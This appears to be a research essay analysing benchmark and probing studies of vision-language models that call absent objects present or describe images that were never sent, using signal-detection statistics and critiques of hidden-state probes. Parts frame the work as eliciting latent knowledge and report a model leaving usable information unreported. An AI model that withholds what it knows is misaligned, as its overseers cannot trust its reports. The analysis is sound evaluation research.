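The theory supposes that every image gives the model some amount of evidence that the part is there. The amounts form one bell curve for images with the part and another, further down, for images without it. The model says "visible" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Call the share of "visible" answers H (the hit rate) for images with the part and F (the false-alarm rate) for images without it. Then

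d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The distance between the two curves is d′, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between them. A negative c means that the model leans towards "visible". Moving the cut-off changes H and F together and leaves d′ alone. If the curves are equally wide, d′ also gives the AUROC:

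AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because the formula compares two random draws, one from each curve, and their difference varies more than either draw does.

*MissingBench-Verified* also includes an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which did worse than any of the nine. It was right on 97.1% of the originals and only 29.4% of the edits. So H is 0.971 and F is 1 − 0.294 = 0.706, and

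d′ = 1.896 − 0.542 ≈ 1.35

c = −½ (1.896 + 0.542) ≈ −1.22

AUROC ≈ Φ(0.96) ≈ 0.83

A model that seems almost unable to detect missing parts would thus rank a random original above a random edit 83% of the time. With the cut-off midway between the curves, it would correctly classify Φ(d′/2), or about 75%, of both the originals and the edits. Much of the difference between 97% and 29% comes from bias.

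A single pair of rates can't test whether the curves are equally wide, but two other results for the same model fit the assumption. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to answer without reasoning first, the probability it gave to "not visible" separated edits from originals with a measured AUROC of 0.82. The researchers also tried a prompt telling the model that it was a careful visual inspector and should think step by step. Correct answers on the edits rose to 45.6%, while false reports of absence on the originals rose from 2.9% to 7.5%. These rates give a d′ of 1.33 and a c of −0.78, so the new prompt moved the cut-off and left discrimination almost unchanged.

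Text models behave much the same way. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to change the models' response bias reliably shifted the cut-off in all 14 usable comparisons but reliably shifted d′ in only three.

The same calculation for the nine newer models, from their published rates, gives the following.

| Model | Originals correct | Edits correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 2.8 | −1.5 |
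| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 2.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 2.2 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 1.5 | −1.0 |

Every model is biased towards answering "visible". GPT-6.1 Sol discriminates best of the nine, as measured by d′, even though it was right on fewer than half of the edits. This ranking is fragile because it depends on the model making only one mistake on 452 originals. If its accuracy on originals were 98.8%, the low end of the confidence interval, its d′ would be 2.2, below Gemini's.

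Qwen3-VL-8B's errors reflect poor discrimination as well as bias. Even with an ideal cut-off, it would be wrong on a quarter of the images, and people hardly ever are. The annotators' perfect score on the originals would make their d′ infinite, a problem that *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) handles by adding half a count to each tally. With that correction, their d′ is about 5.3. A probe on the model's hidden states did better than its answers, at 0.89 to 0.94 in most layers, but the probe may have detected traces of the editing.

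The bias also needs an explanation, and a fairly innocent one is available. Photographs of bicycles without handlebars are rare, so a model with weak evidence should lean towards "visible". With equally wide curves, a cut-off c gives the most correct answers when

P(part absent) / P(part present) = exp(c · d′)

For Qwen3-VL-8B the right-hand side is exp(−1.65), or about 0.19, so its cut-off would be ideal if 84% of the images contained the part. The share is surely higher in ordinary photographs. On this reading, the model combines some evidence that the handlebar is missing with a strong prior that bicycles have handlebars, and its answer is a best guess based on both. That would make a disappointing testbed for ELK, because the answer would match the model's overall estimate and there would be no withheld knowledge to elicit.

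The model's wrong answers fit this explanation poorly. A model that guessed from what it expected to see might sometimes choose "visible but hard to see", but Qwen3-VL-8B chose that answer for only 1.3% of the edited images and "clearly visible" for 69.2%.

### Images that were never sent

Models often describe an image confidently even when none is attached. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about a picture, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without attaching one. Because there was no picture, its contents could not have been mislabelled. The models, which were current in late 2025 and included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the nonexistent image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported ninety-eight people in a nonexistent crowd. Asked about the same missing microscope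 slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. When the prompt told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them described the nonexistent image without expressing doubt 90% to 100% of the time.

The contents are certain in this test, but the answers are ambiguous. GPT-5, one of the models tested, judged the responses and counted every one that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. This count doesn't separate models that took an image to be present from models that went along with a user who implied there was one. The companies' chat products pointed out the missing image more often than their APIs did, until the researchers added "Number of attachments: 1" to the message. With that false line in the message, it is less strange for a model to answer as if an image were attached.

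Asadi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1 the multiple-choice questions of three benchmarks without the pictures, under two conditions. In the first, they did not mention that the pictures were missing. In the second, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with reasons. On MMMU-Pro, a test covering 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 got 48% of the questions right in the first condition. It scored 76% with the pictures, and picking one of the four options at random would give 25%. When told to guess, it did worse than in the first condition on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was less accurate in 23 subjects, more accurate in 5 and equally accurate in 2.

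They hypothesise that the model has two ways of operating. If told to guess, it relies on obvious clues in the question. If it proceeds as though there were a picture, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers. Another possibility is that being told to guess simply makes the model less thorough. Under either explanation, GPT-5.1 had the same questions both times but answered fewer correctly under the more truthful prompt, which told it to guess. The experiment therefore shows that the model left usable information unreported, but that information was about the benchmark, not about any image.

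It also shows that a correct answer to a question about a picture is weak evidence that the model used the picture. POPE is safer in this respect, since the seven models that Lan and colleagues tested fell to near chance without the image. Yet when "unknown" was offered as an extra option, six of the seven never chose it when there was no image. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of images that were mostly noise, but never when the image was missing.

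Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that standard training gives a model little reason to notice. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the correct answer. The lowest loss a model can reach is H(A | Q, V) if it uses the image and H(A | Q) if it ignores it, where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The penalty for ignoring the image is the difference:

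H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

How much a model's training loss increases when it ignores the image depends on how much information the image adds beyond the question. If the wording of a question nearly gives the answer away, ignoring the image barely increases the loss. And since training examples come with the right image, the loss never depends on the model's output when the image is missing.

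They tested the argument by training models to decline when the image was blank or had nothing to do with the question. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of such inputs, and afterwards to 3% to 18%. But one model, trained four times, also refused between 3.5% and 25% of questions with a valid image. The results are good evidence that the training data matter, but they don't show that the models had recognised the bad inputs all along, because the training may have taught them to check.

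### What an answer can establish

A correct answer under a different wording shows that the model could use the information. *Self-asking* relies on this by asking a model a separate question about an object it has just mentioned. But the new wording might only have made the model more inclined to say "no", as amplifying a signal might.

The paired originals can be used to check whether the inspector prompt changed answers regardless of the picture. The prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the edits by 16.2 points, which means that about 23% of its wrong "visible" answers changed to "not visible". If the prompt had the same effect regardless of the picture, 23% of the correct "visible" answers on the originals would also have changed, lowering that score by about 22 points. It fell by only 4.6. Most of the changes were therefore corrections, and the model had usable evidence about at least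 some of the parts it had called visible. A forced choice between two objects, which was also tried in the post on the lamp photographs, avoids the problem because "yes" is no longer an option.

The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can contain information that its chosen answer does not. Lan and colleagues recorded the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Blacking out or replacing the object lowered this difference even though the answer often remained "yes", so some evidence of the change had reached the model's output.

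Answers don't show where the rest of the evidence was lost. A model that is right on 97.1% of original images and 29.4% of edited ones may never have represented that the handlebar was missing, or may have represented it and still answered from expectation. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a single answer doesn't even show whether the model used the image it was given, so it compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image.

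Processing never adds information, so an ideal reader of the hidden states could separate originals from edits at least as well as the model's behaviour does. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this lower limit is an AUROC of about 0.82. An upper limit can't be established by questioning the model, however many questions are asked.

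## Reading presence and absence from hidden states

To show that a model holds more information about an image than its answers reveal, a probe must separate present from absent objects better than the model's output scores do, and this advantage must come only from the object. Several studies report such an advantage, but each result has at least one other possible explanation. Some probes read positions that cannot affect the answer, and others may have picked up traces of image editing or patterns in the wording of the questions.

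### Masked dogs

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPEv2, a successor to POPE. It has 500 photographs from the part of COCO that developers commonly use for training, each with a copy in which a black rectangle hides one object. Each hidden object took up 5% to 25% of the picture, and people checked that it was no longer visible. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered that the object was present in 95.4% of the originals, but correctly answered that it was absent in only 49.0% of the masked copies.

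To find where the error arises, they trained probes to detect dogs. They took 7,000 ordinary photographs, half of them with a dog, and gave each to LLaVA-1.5-7B with the question "Is there a dog in the image?" They averaged the hidden states over either the image positions or the text positions and fitted a linear classifier to the average. They did this for layers 1, 16 and 32 of the language model, and for the image features before they enter it. They tested the probes on 177 photographs in which a black rectangle hid the dog.

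Within the language model, the accuracy of the image-position probes fell with depth from 100% to 94.92%, or about 168 of the 177 photographs. The text-position probes improved after a single layer and stayed more accurate in the deeper layers. The model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" gave the right answer for 80.79% of the photographs, or about 143.

Training on ordinary photographs was a good choice, because a probe that has never seen a black rectangle cannot have learned that rectangles mean "no dog". The test set is less satisfactory, because none of its 177 pictures shows a dog, and a classifier that always output "no dog" would score 100%. The probes surely don't do that, since Li and colleagues selected them on a validation set of ordinary photographs, but they may still be biased towards "no dog" on any picture with a large black patch. Testing them on photographs in which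 the rectangle hides something else and leaves the dog visible would show whether they are.

A lopsided test set can mislead in the other direction too. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, collected POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tried to answer them with CLIP alone, by measuring how well the image matched the phrase "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. CLIP was right 83.01% of the time, and they concluded that the vision encoder detects objects correctly when the full model hallucinates. Their other figures suggest otherwise. CLIP's precision was 83.71% and its recall 98.33%, so if p is the share of these questions that concern a present object,

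accuracy = 1 − 0.0167p − 0.9833p × (1/0.8371 − 1) = 0.8301

which gives p ≈ 0.82. About 82% of LLaVA's errors were therefore failures to report an object that was there, and a classifier that always answered "yes" would have scored 82%. Of the absent objects, which are the actual hallucinations, CLIP caught only about 15%.

### Is the output layer at fault?

From the difference between 94.92% and 80.79%, Li and colleagues conclude that the bias behind hallucination lies mainly in the output layer, which fails to translate accurate hidden states into words. The output layer is itself a linear reading of a single hidden state. For a yes/no question it computes

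score(yes) − score(no) = (w_yes − w_no) · h_last

where h_last is the hidden state at the final position after the last layer, and w_yes and w_no are the rows of the output matrix for the two words. The probe computes

w · (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)/n + b

over n image or text positions, with weights w and a cut-off b that training has fitted to dogs. The two readings differ in the positions they use, in the direction along which they measure, and in where they place the cut-off. Any of these could account for the 25 photographs.

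The difference in positions alone undermines the conclusion. No attention follows layer 32, the last layer, so the 94.92% measures information at the image positions that cannot affect the answer. Averaging over the text positions is a little better because they include the final one. But they also include the word "dog", where the model may have compared the word with the picture without passing the result on.

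A fairer experiment would train a probe on h_last alone and compare its AUROC with that of the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores. If the probe did much better, the evidence would be in h_last but not in the direction that the output matrix uses to separate "yes" from "no". It would still be debatable whether the matrix or the earlier layers were at fault, because the same matrix is used for every question and the earlier layers have to turn "no dog" into "no".

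The study gives two other arguments for its conclusion. First, when LLaVA captions a picture containing a remote control, the output layer scores absent objects such as "TV" and "laptop" higher than absent objects that are less often found with remotes. But each score is the product of a hidden state and the output matrix, so either could cause the preference. Second, retraining only the output layer raised correct denials on the masked copies from 49.0% to 84.2%. But the published F1 score implies that it also lowered recognition of present objects from 95.4% to about 82%. d′, the signal-detection measure of how well the model separates present from absent objects, rose only from 1.66 to 1.92, so the retraining mostly moved the cut-off for answering "yes".

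Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, provide evidence that information could be lost much earlier. They showed VLMs pictures of objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana, and replaced hidden states in a middle layer with those from the same model processing a picture of a yellow banana. Replacing only the hidden state at the final position switched the answer from blue to yellow in 0% to 1% of cases. Replacing the hidden states at every position switched it in 60% to 84%, and in most models the image positions accounted for nearly all of the effect. This suggests that the evidence that decides the answer has not yet reached the final position at that layer, and later layers could fail to move it there.

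The study's main claim is that models that answer "yellow" encode the blue just as well as models that answer "blue". Probes could read the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases. The team also measured how far each model's hidden states moved when the colour changed. Of the ten models, only LLaVA-1.5-7B showed significantly less movement for wrong answers. Distance is a crude measure, because it counts any difference between the two pictures. More importantly, the result may not carry over to absence, because a blue banana gives the model something to see and name, and a missing lamp does not.

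### Words ranked at the picture

The lamp test on LLaVA-1.5-7B used unedited photographs, so no black rectangles could have influenced the readings. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* describes the test and reports each word's rank among the 32,000 vocabulary entries when the Jacobian lens is applied at the image positions. The table compares the median ranks with those from the plain logit lens.

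| Object | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the photograph | 16 | 11 |
| Absent, named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent, not named | 430 | 3,142 |

A median rank does not show how well the lens separates the cases, since the ranks of present and absent objects may overlap. An absent lamp at rank 111 still scores higher than 99.6% of the vocabulary. The comparison is also between different words, "dog" and "lamp", in the same photograph, and some words may score high whatever the picture shows. The same problem arose in the post's reading of CLIP's internal layers, which required subtracting each word's average score over many images. A cleaner test would compare the rank of "lamp" in photographs with and without a lamp.

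The model had answered "yes" to all 39 questions about the absent lamp, but it did much better when asked which of two things was in the picture, such as a lamp or a dog. It gave the expected word for 38 of the 39 photographs with the options in one order and for 37 in the other. Two of the three misses were "Dalmatian" instead of "dog", so the only real error was calling a phone a car.

This rules out the idea that LLaVA could not make sense of these pictures, but it doesn't show that the model registered the missing lamp. Write s for the support that the picture gives to a word. The model can choose correctly whenever

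s(dog) > s(lamp)

and a clearly visible dog is enough to ensure that. The model needs no opinion about lamps beyond a lack of support for them. A yes/no question about a lamp offers no dog for comparison, so the model has to judge whether s(lamp) is low enough on its own. A harder test would offer two absent objects along with the option "neither". Success on that would require the model to reject both.

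The model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured at the position where it forms its answer, started to rise around layer 13, peaked around layer 20 and stayed positive through the final layer. The average curves for present and absent objects were almost identical. This suggests that little of the difference visible at the image positions reaches the answer, although a small average difference can still be consistent enough to rank most photographs correctly.

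These results come from 39 photographs and one small model from 2023. The model never answered "no" in 39 answers, which is compatible with a true "no" rate of up to about 7%. An AUROC near 0.9 estimated from 39 photographs with a lamp and 39 without would have a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. LLaVA-1.5-7B also answers differently in other tests. When Kim and colleagues ran it on POPE, it correctly answered "no" for 88.6% of the randomly chosen absent objects. The lamp test put the question before the image, and that unusual order may have contributed to the model answering "yes" every time.

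### Traces of the editor

The probe in *MissingBench-Verified* avoids several of these problems. It was trained on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with 448 pairs of original and edited photographs. It reads the last position of the prompt, where the model's response begins, so the signal it finds could affect the answer. No photograph was used in both training and testing, even in different edited versions. With shuffled labels, the probe scored 0.50, the score expected by chance.

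The probe's AUROC was 0.87 after the first layer and 0.90 after the second, peaked at 0.94 around layer 21, and was 0.89 at the last layer. The probability the model gave to "not visible" when it answered without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.82. The two figures are comparable because both measure rankings of the same pictures, and the gap at the last layer is about 0.07. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the probe learned from labelled examples of this exact task and the model answered without them. The prompts also differed slightly.

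A larger problem is that the probe may have learned to detect editing instead of missing parts. Its labels were "edited" and "original", and every edited picture differs from its original both in the missing part and in whatever marks the editing left. A generative editor had redrawn most of the edited pictures, usually at a different resolution. The researchers matched the sizes before probing, but resizing can leave its own traces. Human annotators could notice the editing too. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its visible signs at 2.8 for the edited pictures and 1.4 for the originals.

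The score of 0.87 at the first layer is a warning sign, though a slightly ambiguous one. The vision encoder has already processed the picture through many layers of its own, and its output might well encode that a bicycle looks wrong. But the final position has gathered information from the picture and the question only once, which hardly seems enough to check for the particular part the question names. The early signal more likely reflects the picture as a whole, either that the object looks odd or that the picture looks edited.

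Probes near the removed part and far from it scored the same, which is similarly ambiguous. The editor could have left traces everywhere, but patches also exchange information inside the vision encoder, so information about a missing handlebar could have spread to the rest of the picture. The result shows only that the signal isn't confined to where the part used to be.

The careful-inspector prompt made the model say "not visible" more often, but in most layers it raised the probe's AUROC only from 0.89–0.94 to 0.92–0.96. This doesn't settle what the probe detects. The model may already have encoded that the parts were missing, and the new prompt helped it use that information. Or the probe may have been detecting traces of editing, which would be present under any prompt and have little to do with the model's answer.

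### Traces in the wording

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, put the falsehood in the question instead of altering the pictures. They collected 500 film clips of one to five minutes and used a language model to write questions about them. One question is about the colour of a woman's dress when a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. In the misleading version, the polo shirt is blue. The models being tested take video, sound and text as input, and can either choose one of four answers or mark a visual or audio detail in the question as wrong.

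Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details, although they answered 57% to 75% of the ordinary visual questions correctly. The eighth, Qwen3-Omni, rejected 72.8%, but it also rejected many true details and got only 40.6% of the ordinary visual questions right. A more direct question hardly helped. All eight models were right 51% to 55% of the time when asked whether the description was accurate and to explain why, compared with 50% for guessing.

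Linear probes at the final position did much better. Excluding one suspicious case, their highest accuracy at detecting false visual details was 86%, for Qwen2.5-Omni. That figure is inflated, partly because the data had two ordinary questions for every misleading one, so a classifier that always output "ordinary" would score 67%. Half of the ordinary questions were about sound, which also let the probe gain accuracy by distinguishing questions about sound from questions about sight. On equal numbers of true and false visual questions, the probe for the same model scored 79.4%.

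The wording of the questions reveals more about the answers. A classifier that saw only the words, weighted by how distinctive each one was, scored 73.4% without any access to the films. A language model invented the false details and may have used some more often than others. All three visual examples printed in the study change a colour to blue, and the instructions for writing the questions gave a change from red to blue as their example. If shirts are described as blue more often in false details than in true ones, a classifier can use the word "blue" to help identify the false ones.

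To remove such clues, Nguyen and colleagues turned each question into 384 numbers with sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a sentence. They fitted a linear map from the hidden states to these numbers and deleted the part of each hidden state that the map used:

h_res = h − V Vᵀ h

The columns of V are the directions in the hidden state from which the map could predict the text. New probes trained on what remained after removing these directions detected false visual details with 77% to 81% accuracy, about 3 to 7 points above the word-based classifier. These figures again exclude the suspicious case.

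A classifier using the sentence-BERT numbers scored only 66.8%, so these numbers miss some of the clues that the word-based classifier found, and the correction may leave those clues in h_res. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the probes with a carefully tuned text classifier. Such a classifier might close a gap of 3 to 7 points. For false audio details there is no such gap, since the corrected probes scored 65% to 70% and a classifier using the words alone scored 71.4%.

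The result for Baichuan-Omni-1.5 is suspicious. At the second layer, its probe scored 99.3% on visual details, and 99.8% after the correction. The study attributes this to the raw output of the image and sound encoders. That can't be right, because each clip, and therefore the encoders' output, is the same in the ordinary and misleading versions. Something else must have distinguished the two versions, and the correction did not remove it.

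The case for a real signal is still better here than in *MissingBench-Verified*, since the films contain no edits that could reveal the answer. Some of the signal fades by the last layer, where a probe for false details of either kind scored 63% to 66% across six models, compared with 70% to 72% at the best layer. Some of it did reach the output. When the seven under-rejecting models failed to choose the correct rejection, it was their second choice for 23.0% of the misleading questions, compared with 15.2% for the same option on the ordinary versions. The researchers had the scores of all six options for every question but did not report how well the rejection score separated true from false details, so it is unclear how much of the gap a different cut-off would remove.

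The signal may reflect how plausible the whole question sounds given the film, rather than whether the specific detail is false. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking this by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the probe's output changes. The test also isn't mainly about objects, since only 27 of the 500 false visual details swap one type of object for another. Most concern people's actions, positions, identity or appearance.

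### One picture, several paraphrases

*Mirage Probes* also keeps the picture fixed and changes the question as little as possible. The researchers used a language model to help write four paraphrases of each question, and ran two VLMs on every version, with and without the image. If a model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, they labelled its response to the image a mirage, meaning that the model probably had not relied on the image. If the model replied without the image that it could not see anything, they labelled its response to the image genuine. They then paired wordings of the same question where one produced a mirage and the other a genuine response.

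Linear probes on the hidden states during the response with the image distinguished the two labels with 57% to 75% accuracy, depending on the model and benchmark. A simple classifier using only the words of the responses scored 45% to 67%. In the closest case, the probe scored 68.0% and the classifier 66.7%. The researchers found no signal in the vision encoder. Both members of a pair share an image, so a signal there would have indicated a mistake.

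The study's main weakness is its labels, which don't show whether the model used the image. A model may correctly diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray and also guess pneumonia when the X-ray is missing. The researchers would call its response a mirage even though it used the image. Because the label describes what the model would have done without the image, the probe may detect only whether certain wording encourages the model to guess. The most striking accuracies, of up to 98%, come from probes on the difference between the hidden states with and without the image. This is close to circular, since the labels come from comparing the responses under the same two conditions. For the attention components, the researchers report the best test result across all components and layers, and with so many attempts some would do well by chance.

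So the study provides little evidence about whether a model knows what is in a picture. Its pairing is still worth keeping, because nearly identical questions about the same picture give a probe far fewer irrelevant differences to exploit.

### Crossing pictures with questions

Kim and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to absent words using pairs of unedited photographs, such as a dog on a meadow and a dog on a bed. They asked the model about both the meadow and the bed for each photograph, so the word "bed" is correct for one and wrong for the other. A classifier therefore also cannot succeed by learning which words tend to be wrong.

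They trained a linear classifier on those neurons and then tested it on POPE, which has different photographs and questions. On POPE's hardest questions, the classifier recognised 91.5% of the absent objects, compared with 68.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B's own answers, but only 78.2% of the present objects, compared with 90.7%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.15 for the classifier and 1.81 for the answers, so the classifier is better at telling present objects from absent ones, but part of its gain on absent objects comes from a shift towards "no". For the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, the same calculation gives nearly equal values of 2.32 and 2.25. Results from two models are weak evidence for a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the gap in LLaVA exists in better models.

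Crossing could also solve the problem of editing traces. *MissingBench-Verified* has 98 photographs that come in several edited versions, each missing a different part. Take two versions of the same bicycle and ask about both parts:

| | Is there a handlebar? | Is there a front wheel? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy without the handlebar | no | yes |
| Copy without the front wheel | yes | no |

Both pictures now contain traces of editing, and each picture and each question has one "yes" and one "no". Suppose that a probe's score were only the sum of something about the picture, a, and something about the question, b. To get all four cases right with a cut-off t, it would need

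a(no handlebar) + b(wheel) > t and a(no wheel) + b(handlebar) > t

a(no handlebar) + b(handlebar) < t and a(no wheel) + b(wheel) < t

The two scores that must be above t add up to more than 2t, and the two that must be below t add up to less than 2t. But both sums contain the same four terms, so no linear probe can meet all these conditions. A linear probe can get all four cases right only if the hidden state already contains some combination of the picture and the question. This rules out editing traces and telltale wording as explanations, as long as they act separately. It also rules out a general impression that the bicycle looks odd.

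Further precautions would address the other objections. The probe should read the final position, as in *MissingBench-Verified*, and researchers should compare its AUROC with that of the model's "yes" score under the same prompt. They should train the probe on some objects and test it on others, because a probe that works only for bicycles may have learned something specific to bicycles. They should also include the negated question, "Is the handlebar missing?" Measuring a gap of 0.07 with any confidence would take a few hundred photographs, and some of these should be unedited, such as photographs of a room before and after someone carries out the lamp.

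The models must also make mistakes on these pictures, or there will be no gap to study. The most informative cases would be pictures where one of the parts is missing but the model answers "yes" to both questions. In these cases, researchers could check whether the probe separates the right answers from the wrong ones better than the model's own score does.

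## Internal signals as detectors of hallucinated words in captions

When a model describes a photograph, it chooses which objects to mention. It also takes its own earlier words as input, and draws each new word from

P(next word | image, request, caption so far)

A caption that already lists a refrigerator, an oven and a sink makes "microwave" a likely next word, even if the kitchen in the picture has none. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some hallucinations persist after they mask the parts of the picture the model attended to most when it wrote the word. In a kitchen example from the paper's supplement, the logit lens decoded the attended region as "vent", but the model wrote "microwave".

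A detector gives each object word in a caption a score, which should be higher for hallucinated objects than for real ones. Detecting hallucinations in captions is harder than detecting wrong answers to yes/no questions. POPE's yes/no questions include some about random absent objects that few models would mention, whereas a caption contains only objects to which the model assigned a high enough probability to mention. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on the outputs of attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions. Across four models, its average AUROC was 0.96 on POPE but only 0.75 on captions of COCO photographs.

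### What the detectors compute

Jiang and colleagues define the internal confidence for an object as the highest probability that the logit lens assigns to the object's word across all layers and visual tokens. When LLaVA described a church with a clock tower, for example, the confidence was 98% for the clock, 7% for a car and 2% for a person. They treated any object below 10% as a hallucination in LLaVA, and used this rule to choose objects to erase from the image states.

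For objects mentioned in the models' captions, internal confidence reached an AUROC of 0.68 for LLaVA and 0.83 for InstructBLIP. The probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote the caption scored only 0.47 and 0.55, respectively. A known weakness of internal confidence is that the lens may decode a person as "skier" or "girl", which leaves little probability for "person".

Other detectors use attention. At each layer, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current position and all earlier ones, and the weights determine how much information it takes from each. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) is the origin of a score called SVAR, which adds up the weight that a word places on the picture:

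SVAR = (1/H) · sum over layers, heads and visual tokens of A(word, visual token)

where A is an attention weight and H is the number of heads per layer. A low value suggests a hallucination. *PAS* (2025) instead adds up the weight on earlier words of the caption, usually in a single layer:

PAS = (1/H) · sum over heads and earlier caption words of A(word, earlier word)

The hypothesis is that a word is probably false if it depends heavily on the caption and little on the image, so a high value suggests a hallucination.

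Another group of methods compares the hidden state at the word with hidden states elsewhere. Contextual Lens takes the word's highest cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) to any visual token. *GLSim* (2025) averages two similarities. The global one compares the word with the end of the prompt to measure how well it fits the whole scene. The local one compares the word with the visual tokens where the logit lens gives it the highest probability. Newer proposals look at finer detail, such as how widely a word's attention scatters across the picture, which *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) measures.

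Wang and colleagues use the logit lens to read the three visual tokens that a word attends to most in the later layers, then check whether any reading resembles the word. On 500 LLaVA captions, this method had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for both internal confidence and SVAR. It looks for evidence only in the parts of the image the word attends to most, while the evidence behind internal confidence can come from anywhere in the image.

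They also sorted the hallucinations by masking the attended patches and having the model write a new caption. About two thirds of the hallucinated words disappeared. They attribute these to ambiguous patches, such as a dark, blurry rectangle that the model described as a cell phone, and the rest to context. The proportions are uncertain, because almost any change to a picture can alter a long caption. In one example, masking removed the handbag from the caption but also changed the single parked car to two. Masking random patches would show how many hallucinations disappear by chance.

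### Predicting errors before the first word

A probe can also predict hallucinations before the model has written anything. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 10,000 questions about images and trained small neural networks to predict from the hidden states whether each response would contain a hallucination. Probes on the final layer at the last position of the question had an average AUROC of 0.87, which reached 0.93 for Gemma-3-12B. Probes that used only features from the vision encoder averaged 0.69.

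These probes did not read captions, so they could not have learned that words late in a caption are often false, but they could have used other shortcuts. Two thirds of the questions called for a yes or no, and the model forms that answer at the last position. If a model's errors are mostly false "yes" answers, a probe can do well just by detecting that the answer will be "yes". The error rate also varied from about 6% to 47% between subject areas, so a probe can do better by recognising the subject. The AUROC was still 0.88 within questions about objects, but it was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, within questions about time and video, where the models erred most.

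Kogilathota and colleagues also split the questions at random into training and test sets. POPE, one of their sources, has several questions about each photograph, so the same photograph could appear in both. Even without these problems, a warning given before the first word of a caption could not identify which object will be false.

### A word's position in the caption

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, Princeton, October 2026) found that many caption detectors hardly outperform a method that ignores both the picture and the model. The researchers had six models describe 5,000 COCO photographs in detail. The models were InstructBLIP, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The researchers labelled objects with CHAIR and scored only the first mention of each. On average, about a fifth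 of the objects were hallucinated.

They tested seven detectors. Five were the internal ones above (internal confidence, SVAR, PAS, Contextual Lens and GLSim). The other two used only the model's output: the word's negative log-probability, and the entropy of the distribution over possible next words, which is high when many words are about equally likely. The baseline was the word's position, counted from the start of the caption.

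| Detector | Average AUROC, six models | Fall in score due to position, LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.703 | score did not fall |
| Entropy | 0.719 | score did not fall |
| Contextual Lens | 0.732 | 20% |
| Internal confidence | 0.762 | score cannot change |
| GLSim | 0.795 | 67% |
| PAS | 0.812 | 98% |
| SVAR | 0.813 | 93% |
| Position | 0.797 | |
| Position divided by caption length | 0.805 | |

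An AUROC of 0.797 for position means that a randomly chosen hallucinated object comes later in its caption than a randomly chosen real one about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models may infer further objects from those they have already mentioned, as with the microwave. Models also tend to describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later.

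The attention scores depend partly on a word's position because the caption grows as the model writes it. Suppose that the model spreads each word's attention evenly over 576 visual tokens, 20 words of instructions and the caption so far. Earlier caption words then receive 1.5% (9/605) of the tenth word's attention and 14% (99/695) of the hundredth's, while the picture's share drops from 95% to 83%. Both scores would rank the words exactly in order of position, whatever the photograph showed. Real attention is far from even, but a longer caption still has more tokens that can receive it.

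A correlation with position does not show that a detector relies on it, because later objects may really have less support in the picture. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the captions. They took objects from the fifth sentence onwards, removed every sentence before the one containing the object, and computed the scores again. This moves the word to an earlier position, but it also removes what the earlier sentences described. In a second version they replaced those sentences with empty ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." The word then stays roughly where it was, but the content is gone. The share due to position is in effect

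share = 1 − (fall in score after replacing) / (fall in score after removing)

Removal lowered SVAR by 1 standard deviation and replacement lowered it by 0.07, so position accounts for 93% of the fall. PAS was even closer to a pure measure of position.

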